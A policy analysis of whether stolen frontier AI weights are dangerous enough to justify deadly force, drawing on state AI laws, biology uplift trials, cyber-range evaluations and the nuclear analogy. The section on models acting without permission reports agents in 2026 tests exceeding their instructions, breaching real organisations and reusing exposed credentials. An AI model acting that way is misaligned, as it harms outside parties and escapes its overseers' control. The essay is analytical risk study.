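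California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, comes closer to a definition based on injury. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

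The definition would have to omit the billion-dollar alternative if it were to govern deadly force. OpenAI's framework has a similar problem, since it counts hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as severe harm even if nobody is hurt.

A hand grenade is inherently dangerous property although it would rarely kill 50 people, so California's threshold of 50 victims is much stricter than anything in the Defense Department's rules. There is a case for applying a stricter threshold to weights, because a thief must do far more with a model than with a grenade before anyone dies.

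SB 53 also excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model, the broad category that includes frontier models. If a model gives out a recipe that is also in a library book, that doesn't count against its developer, but it still might if the recipe is otherwise available only from a rival's open-weight model. A rule about theft should exclude information available from either source.

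The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through a model's conduct with no meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The difference between California's threshold of 50 victims and New York's original 100 has no basis in the technology, because legislators chose a level of harm much as they might choose the penalty for a crime.

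Neither state's definition provides a way to test a model. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, which leaves the technical question to them. GovAI notes that the California, New York and European rules were partly based on company frameworks. A regulator looking to those laws for an independent line would often end up relying on the developers' own documents.

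The European Union does much the same. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on health, safety, fundamental rights and the European market. The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show compliance, covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers set their own risk tiers under the Code, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, has tiers for all four risks.

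A developer could follow the Code's structure without making its models safe. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework drawn mainly from the Code, and warned that it did not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The European category is also much too broad to serve as a legal line for deadly force, because manipulation and damage to a market can be serious without physically threatening anyone.

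### Why training compute measures scale

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just above that threshold, if every token used all the weights. The EU presumes that a model can pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, although the developer may try to rebut the presumption.

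In January 2025 the Commerce Department applied such a line to weights themselves, creating an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a license to send these weights abroad. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it.

The export rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so its boundary would have risen as better models became public. This feature is worth keeping because it roughly accounts for the danger a model adds beyond what is already public, which most of the developers' thresholds do not do.

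Its main threshold still measured the amount of computation used in training. Two developers could each use 10²⁶ operations to train equally large models, one with detailed virology in its training text and one without. Both models would fall in the same legal class, even though a would-be attacker could learn much more from the first.

A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. If developers get three times better at using computing power each year, the rate in Anthropic's example, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A model with the same dangerous ability would then be far below the line. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, could have a similar effect.

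President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting requirements at 10²⁶ training operations for most models, but at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold made sense only because the subject of the training mattered as well as its size. Regulators can use compute to decide which models to test first, but they need the tests to establish whether a model is dangerous.

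### Hazard levels set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November 2026 proposal, would have the government, rather than developers, set hazard levels for AI, as it does for nuclear facilities. The Energy Department categorizes its nuclear facilities by whether an accident could have serious effects beyond the site, across the site, or only in the immediate area. It uses threshold quantities of radioactive material to support these categories.

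This is a better pattern for a legal line than a company's safety policy, because a public body would make the decision and could apply the same standard to every developer. An AI agency could define its highest level as "could help a novice kill thousands of people", but it would still need an agreed test for whether a model belonged there, and rules for how hard testers must try to bring out the model's abilities.

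### How the thresholds compare as legal lines

| Possible line | Precision | Measurability | Resistance to gaming | Fit with a threat to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' biological thresholds | Moderate: the harm is fairly clear, the amount of help is not | Moderate, with expert tests | Low | Good |
| Developers' cyber thresholds | Moderate | Fairly good, with attacks on real systems | Low | Partial: many attacks injure nobody |
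| Developers' AI research thresholds | Moderate | Moderate, from the pace of work | Low | Poor |
| California and New York definitions | Good on the size of the harm, poor on the model's part in it | Poor before an incident | Low to moderate | Good only without the financial alternative |
| EU systemic risk | Poor, apart from the compute presumption | Mixed | Moderate | Poor |
| 10²⁶ training operations | High | High, with honest records | Moderate | Poor |
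| Government hazard levels | Depends on the definitions | Poor until there is an agreed test | Potentially high | Good if the law counts only bodily harm |

Developers can game a capability threshold in either direction. A developer that wants fewer restrictions can test a model without the tools or further training that would bring out its abilities. One that wants government protection for its weights can search hard for alarming results and emphasize any risks its tests can't rule out. Brundage and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders can't reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Without access to the model and the test records, a regulator could miss either kind of distortion.

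Commitments about protection are also hard to check when they don't state how sure a developer must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance and so committed OpenAI to little. A statute would have to state that level, both for finding a model dangerous and for securing it afterward.

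The most usable legal line would start from the developers' threshold for known biological weapons, which a model meets if, without safeguards, it significantly helps people with basic training make and use a weapon that could kill many people. The law would have to drop financial damage as a criterion and compare the model's help with what people could get from other models and sources at the time. A public body would need to test the model, find that it meets the threshold, and list it by name.

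## Would stolen weights put lives at risk?

Tests since 2025 show that frontier models can help with some of the work behind a biological attack and can break into well-built computer networks without human help. None of these tests shows that holding the weights is enough to threaten anyone's life. The holder always has to do something more, though how much varies widely. A person planning a biological attack still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it. A stolen hacking model can do most of an intrusion by itself, and a model that exceeds its instructions may cause harm even if its owner isn't malicious.

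### What a thief would still need

A thief first needs a computer large enough to run the model. Developers rarely publish the size of their frontier models, but a model with 1 trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Many servers contain eight data-center chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, which is enough to hold it. A foreign intelligence service or a well-funded gang could buy or rent one. The thief probably couldn't run the model immediately on a home computer, so the need for hardware would delay the harm but do little to prevent it.

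The remaining steps depend on the kind of harm.

| What the holder needs | Biological attack | Lethal cyberattack | Agent that exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A server | A server | A server, and an internet connection for the agent |
| Skill | Laboratory skill, which advice only partly replaces | Much less, because the model can do most of the work | Enough to start the agent |
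| Materials | A laboratory, supplies and a pathogen | A route into a system that people's lives depend on | Tools and accounts the agent can use |
| Intent | To hurt people | To hurt people, or indifference to whether they get hurt | None |
| What could still prevent deaths | Failed experiments, detection, medical treatment | Security staff, backup systems, manual controls | The agent may never reach anything dangerous |

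Whether anyone would use stolen weights to kill people depends on who ends up with them. The states most able to steal weights already employ virologists and hackers, and they have strong reasons not to start an epidemic that could reach their own people. But if a thief posts the weights online, anyone can get them, including the few people who want to kill strangers. A leak by a thief with no interest in violence could therefore be more dangerous than a theft by a hostile government.

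Under the Defense Department's definition, a particular thief's intentions don't matter, so the evidence has to show how directly and reliably possessing the weights leads to injury.

### Biology on paper

Models are very good at answering questions about laboratory biology. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. This result is little evidence of how much a model would help an untrained thief, who may not know what to ask or be able to spot a wrong answer.

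In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Average accuracy was about 5 percent with only the internet and over 17 percent with a model. Novices with a model therefore got more than three times as many answers right, but still got about four out of five wrong. The study's headline figure, a 4.16-fold gain, is higher because it compares the odds of a right answer, which are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

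The gain was similar on the most worrying subjects. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7 percent and those without scored 5.1 percent. On a test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3 and 10.4 percent. The exception was a virology test with long-form answers, on which the two groups did about equally well (53.4 percent with models and 58.2 percent without). People who can answer many separate questions correctly may still be unable to plan a project.

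The novices got this help even though the models still had their usual safeguards. A thief could remove those, so the study may understate how much stolen weights would help an attacker. The same problem affects a 2024 exercise in which RAND asked teams to plan biological attacks with or without a model. RAND found no significant difference in the quality of the plans, but the teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

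Trained people seem to gain more from a model when they write plans. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write out how to reconstruct a virus. Those with the model did about twice as well as those with only the internet. In a later trial, which Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview, experts with models earned 64 percent of the available marks, and experts without them earned 37 percent. The graders found flaws in even the best plans and judged none of them fully workable.

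An expert can ask more precise questions than a novice and is more likely to catch a mistake in the reply. The person most likely to use stolen weights to build a weapon may therefore be a biologist who lacks knowledge in one or two specialties and can get it from the model. Such people are far rarer than novices, but they start much closer to success.

### Biology at the bench

A correct answer is of little use to someone who lacks basic laboratory skills, such as keeping cells alive. The best evidence on practical work comes from Active Site, a research organization that ran a randomized trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of building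 a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which supplies to use. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

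The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the share of participants who reached each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

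Hong and colleagues also combined the results in a statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the three core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6 percent who succeeded without AI, that gives the following:

- best estimate: 6.6% × 1.32 ≈ 8.7%
- low end: 6.6% × 0.69 ≈ 4.6%
- high end: 6.6% × 2.35 ≈ 15.5%

Even at the high end, more than four in five novices would have failed after eight weeks in an equipped laboratory.

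The records of their conversations help explain why. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies for the assembly task. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique should look like.

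The trial is more relevant to theft than the computer-based studies are because its models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous biological questions. A thief would go further by removing the models' trained refusals, or by giving the models extra training and software for laboratory work.

The trial was easier in several ways than an attack would be. The organizers supplied the building, equipment and materials, and simplified some tasks. Participants didn't have to combine the steps into one complete project, hide what they were doing or obtain a controlled pathogen.

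The finding of no clear difference is also poor evidence against a moderate effect, though it is good evidence against an enormous one. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance if AI had tripled them.

The models are also old. Participants used systems from mid-2025, and the frontier models of December 2026 are much more capable. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the trial's senior authors, recommends running such trials every six months and piloting new designs that would measure how much AI helps experts. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether these trials overstate or understate the effect in the real world.

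On this evidence, possessing model weights doesn't meet the Defense Department's test. Someone who steals a model has advice but must still get the materials, do months of skilled work and avoid being caught, whereas a stolen vial of anthrax bacteria already contains what makes people ill. For weights to meet the test, a trial would have to show that people with a current model regularly complete work that similar people without it cannot.

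### Breaking into networks

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, and a model can carry out many of the steps itself. The evidence here is newer and much stronger than in biology. Most of it comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models. The institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over.

One of these, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company's weakly defended network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version did better a month later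 and also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates industrial equipment. In December the institute published results for "Zero Energy", its hardest range so far.

| Published | Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
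| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed many standard security practices and, unlike in The Last Ones, did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models solved it without human help. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the tested models were close to what a thief would have.

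The attacks were also cheap, with a median cost of about $168 per takeover for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen before in its ranges. This suggests that someone holding stolen weights wouldn't have to be an expert, because being able to start the model and describe a target may be enough.

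The test was still easier than an attack on a well-run organization. Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the designers had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold inside. But the institute calls its results "a floor", since more time or better tools might bring out more ability.

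The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* recounts how the institute's estimate of progress changed. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber ability of frontier models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. At the first rate, ability would multiply by about 2.8 in a year, and at the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. A finding that a model can't attack some kind of system may therefore be out of date within months.

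### From a break-in to a death

The victim of a network takeover normally loses data, money or working time. But people can die if the network controls machinery or medical care, so tests on industrial systems are the most informative about bodily harm.

Mythos Preview's first attempt at Cooling Tower failed because it got stuck in the office network and never properly reached the industrial part. The newer version succeeded three times in May, so the barrier was temporary. In October, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated laboratory with industrial control equipment. According to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They got from the edge of the network to the control systems in just over 16 minutes, and they moved physical equipment.

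An attack that can move equipment in a laboratory would not necessarily kill anyone in a real facility. Water plants have chemical alarms and staff who can close a valve by hand, and hospitals have backup power and nurses who can ventilate a patient manually. These protections sometimes fail, but an attacker who gains access to the controls can't rely on them failing.

Companies that run or supply critical systems are nonetheless worried. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The targets it mentions include hospitals and water treatment plants. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years,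 according to the headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief*. These are forecasts by well-informed people, but some of the companies sell the models or the defenses.

Real-world attacks have so far been less impressive than the tests. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Centre's chief executive warned in early November of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the large number of newly discovered flaws. Software makers were meanwhile fixing flaws rapidly. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

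Three weeks later the Centre did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were exploiting long-known weaknesses, often with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The Centre found that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave a typical attacker no new capability. None of these attackers needed to steal frontier weights. Stolen weights would give a thief a much stronger tool, but these attacks give no direct evidence of what people would do with it.

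### The claim about classified systems

The most alarming public claim about a model's hacking ability came from Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a hearing on June 11, 2026, he recounted what General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), had told him about Mythos. In Warner's words, the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours".

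Many people on social media took this to mean an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* points out that Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of new models before release, and that posts left this out. Tom's Hardware describes the episode as a controlled security evaluation, in which an organization lets testers attack its systems to find weaknesses.

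Even in context, the remark is weak evidence. It is a senator's account of a private conversation, and no government agency has publicly confirmed it, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes. The public doesn't know which systems the model attacked, how much access it started with, or whether anyone was trying to stop it. Those details made a large difference in the AI Security Institute's tests.

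If the claim is accurate, a foreign government with the stolen weights might learn many American secrets. Some of those, such as the names of informants or the position of a submarine, could get people killed, but only if somebody found the secret and acted on it. The damage to national security would be a better reason to call the model an asset vital to national security than to call it inherently dangerous.

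### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and the software updates that hospitals and power companies install. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers using Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) calls both attacks substantial research advances that affected no system in use.

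On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

Government descriptions of the danger differed. On December 2, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a notice from three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both descriptions may be right if the flaws seriously threaten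 secrets that must be kept for years but are hard to exploit widely today.

This case shows how weights can be dangerous even when a developer keeps the dangerous knowledge secret. The companies can lock up their notes on the weaknesses, but someone who stole the models that found them would know the weaknesses exist and could have the models look for them again. Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened security around both the findings and their most capable models.

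The danger should also shrink with time. The newer, quantum-resistant standards use different mathematics, and both companies plan to finish switching their systems to them in the first half of 2027. Once most organizations have switched too, a stolen model's ability to find the old weaknesses will matter much less, even though the weights themselves will not have changed.

Broken cryptography mostly exposes information and money. It could contribute to deaths if an attacker used it to impersonate the operator of a dangerous machine, but that would be a separate attack with its own obstacles. Neither company has suggested that holding the models puts anyone in immediate physical danger.

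Someone with stolen weights could generally do harm sooner through a cyberattack than through a biological attack, but the harm is less likely to be bodily. A thief with a server and a target might break into a network within a day, which is fast enough to count as imminent on almost any reading. But skill at breaking into company networks isn't enough to meet the Defense Department's definition, and nobody has shown that a model can reliably get past both the defenders and the safety systems of a place where a successful attack would kill people. A test that showed this on a realistic copy of a staffed hospital or water plant would bring a hacking model much closer to the definition than any current biological evidence does.

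### Models that act without permission

A stolen model could be dangerous even if the thief is only careless and doesn't want to do harm. Developers increasingly run models as agents, which plan a task and carry it out over many steps, using software tools and often the internet. An agent can pursue its task in ways its user never asked for and wouldn't have allowed.

That happened repeatedly in 2026. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, and the company later acknowledged in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On July 28, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute's investigation found that agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to its *Incident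 Report*. The agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had disabled some of their safety filters.

Over the same summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gained access to real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

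These incidents happened in organizations with specialists, monitoring and a reason to be careful. A thief would probably have less of all three. Suppose a small criminal group buys the stolen weights, removes the model's refusals and asks it to find passwords for one company. If the agent moves on to the company's suppliers, including a hospital, the group may not notice or may not know how to stop it. The developer couldn't shut the agent down either, because it wouldn't control the server.

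The 2026 incidents differ from ordinary use, however, because they arose in tests of hacking ability, where someone had already told the agents to attack something. The agents went beyond the intended target, which is less surprising than an agent starting to hack while organizing a calendar. The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about careless holders who use a stolen model for attacks than about every unauthorized holder.

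An agent can use a reused password to enter a network without endangering anyone's life. For people to die, the agent would have to reach a system that lives depend on and interfere with it badly enough to kill before anyone disconnected it. Such an accident is possible, and the industrial tests show that models have some of the necessary skills. But it is uncertain both whether an agent would exceed its instructions and whether it would do so in a system where that would kill people.

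### Using a stolen model to build a stronger one

Google worries that a thief could use a stolen model to automate AI research. That would require enough computing power as well as a capable model. Frontier models already do original technical work, as the Zero Energy results and the cryptographic discoveries show, but a thief with one server would be severely short of computing power.

Take the eight chips that could hold a model with 1 trillion weights. A chip of that class can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might use about 40 percent of that capacity. Training a new model with 10²⁶ operations, the amount in California's definition, would then take:

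10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 990 years

Training a model from scratch with 10,000 chips would take a little over nine months. The thief could save much of that time by improving the stolen model, and might find more efficient methods with its help. Even so, a serious attempt to overtake the leading developers would need a data center, so the danger comes mainly from states and very large companies.

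Under the Defense Department's wording, a stolen model's ability to speed up AI research doesn't make possessing it an imminent threat to life, because any harm would come from a new model built with that research, long after the theft.

A stolen agent that is ready to run comes closer to meeting the definition, because the wording covers careless holders as well as malicious ones. Explosives belong in the class partly because people can set them off without meaning to hurt anyone. But a single mistake with explosives can kill, while an agent's mistake would also have to reach something lethal through a network. The incidents of 2026 don't show that this is likely enough to call imminent.

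## How well does the comparison with nuclear material hold?

A stolen frontier model is worse than stolen plutonium in one respect, because nobody can get it back once the thief has copied it. But the model may not stay dangerous for long. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in plutonium bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, whereas a model that leads the field in January may be no more capable by the end of the year than models anyone can download for free.

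### What the advocates propose

People who compare frontier models with nuclear material usually start with what happens after a theft. The developer can't recall the file, and the developer's safeguards don't protect a stolen copy. If the model could help someone start an epidemic, a single theft could lead to mass death. Only a few companies build such models, so the government could realistically guard the models, much as it guards the few sites that hold large amounts of plutonium.

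A frontier model is most like a small plutonium store before its release, when fewer machines need a copy. Once it has millions of users, it has to run on many machines, often in data centers that belong to cloud companies, so there may be copies at many sites.

CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in a speech on June 30, 2026 that it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (published by the CIA as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). But he proposed no controls on weights. He wanted the CIA to adopt AI faster, and described a plan to complete most technology purchases within six months, a process that had often taken three years or more.

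In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) describes the leading AI laboratories as "more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" than ordinary companies. For the riskiest models, he proposes government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that makes the models and the methods for building them state secrets. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. He doesn't mention deadly force. His greatest worry is that China will reach advanced AI first, perhaps by stealing it, and gain a lasting military and economic advantage. That is a better reason to class the weights as assets vital to national security than as inherently dangerous property.

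The most detailed proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium because chips are physical, hard to make and countable. But they compare weights to secret information about weapons, such as instructions for making a pathogen, which can't be contained once it is public.

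Energy Department guards are allowed to shoot to stop a thief from taking plutonium, but not solely to keep a weapon design secret. If weights are more like the design, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, the nuclear comparison supports secrecy and strong security more than it supports shooting thieves.

Hendrycks and colleagues also reject security strong enough to stop a superpower. They argue that it would take years and drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They want protection against terrorists and insiders who might leak weights for ideological reasons. Their proposals include limiting access to the weights, vetting employees and sharing intelligence with companies. They also suggest that developers announce they have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they have, so that thieves would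 be afraid to use stolen weights.

### Where weights differ from plutonium

Critics of the comparison argue that AI is useful in far more areas than nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, note that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. They add that governments don't regulate advanced degrees like weapons, even though more physics PhDs can also make it easier for a country to acquire weapons of mass destruction.

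Useful things can still need guarding. The Defense Department counts dangerous pathogens as inherently dangerous property even though researchers need them to develop vaccines. Customers can use a frontier model without holding its weights, so protecting the weights from theft doesn't limit their use. The model's usefulness is a much stronger objection to licensing and secrecy, which could restrict ordinary users and researchers.

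Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no scarce ingredient. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, so a government can control the weapons by controlling those materials. The nearest equivalent in AI is chips, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them, and developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. One reply is that a particular ability can be scarce for a time even if its ingredients aren't. While only one or two companies have a model that can do something dangerous, a thief can get that ability only from them.

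The plainest physical difference is that a thief can make a million copies of a stolen weights file but can't multiply a stolen kilogram of plutonium. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a reason to doubt that anyone can stop AI from spreading. But it also makes physical protection against the first theft more important. The police could make the public safer by recovering stolen plutonium even years later, but recovering a drive achieves little if the thief has already uploaded its contents.

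Weights also cause no harm by themselves, but plutonium doesn't explode by itself either. A thief would have to build a working bomb around it, which takes rare skills and equipment. The Defense Department still lists plutonium as inherently dangerous property, so weights can't be ruled out just because a thief would need to take further steps to cause harm. But plutonium is among the hardest parts of a bomb to get, so whoever steals it has overcome one of the main obstacles. Stealing weights comes closer to overcoming the main obstacles to a cyberattack than to a biological attack, which still needs skilled laboratory work.

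Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that controls on AI could last. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they recall that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was enforceable, they argue, because nuclear weapons are hard to build without enriched uranium. But rival states can match a frontier model within months, so controls on AI would keep weakening and governments would keep tightening them.

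Experts have been too pessimistic about controls before. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. Those four never acquired them, which shows that proliferation isn't inevitable. But they would have needed years of visible, expensive work to build a bomb, whereas an AI developer can catch up as part of its ordinary business.

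As an alternative, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, made resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks. For biology, resilience would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. For cybersecurity, it would mean helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix their weaknesses. These measures work whether an attacker uses a stolen model, a free one or no model at all.

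According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary rules, including limits on what companies may sell. They answer that a rule is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Permission to shoot thieves would apply before the predicted harm occurred, and under the Defense Department's directive a local commander could apply it without new legislation. It would fall on the thief, though, while a licensing rule would restrict developers who had done nothing wrong.

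However, resilience and guards can work together. A hospital that needs a year to repair its network benefits if the strongest hacking model stays locked up for that year. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, but argue that it can't be the main defense if others will soon have the same ability.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, but an old AI model does not, because its usefulness depends on how well it performs compared with what everyone else has.

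### How to measure added danger

The harm that a theft makes possible, beyond what freely available models and other sources already allow, is its added danger. Researchers call this kind of comparison marginal-risk analysis. They begin with a particular attacker and a particular attack, and work out what that attacker could already do with search engines, textbooks, existing software and open-weight models. They also consider how well current defenses would cope. Then they test the new model, ideally without its safeguards, and see what changes. In simple form:

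added danger = chance of harm with the stolen weights − chance of harm without them

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 2 percent chance of carrying out an attack with freely available tools and a 5 percent chance with a stolen frontier model, so the theft adds 3 percentage points. Six months later, a new open-weight model raises the group's chance to 4.5 percent without any theft. Stealing the older model would then add only half a percentage point, even though the attack is now more than twice as likely as before.

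Whether a model counts as dangerous depends heavily on the baseline. The developers' policies use fixed baselines, so a model could count as dangerous forever, even after everyone had something better. A rule about theft needs to compare the model with the tools available on the day of the theft.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs such as fuzzers, which test software by feeding it huge numbers of unexpected inputs, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. These programs were free to everyone, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. A model that finds flaws should therefore be compared with these programs, not with an unaided person. That comparison is fair, but it covers only part of what the newest models do. A fuzzer can't plan and carry out a whole intrusion, which OpenAI's Astra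 models did in the AI Security Institute's hardest test.

The result also depends on who the thief is, which the Defense Department's definition does not account for. An official deciding before the weights were stolen would need to consider the whole range of plausible thieves.

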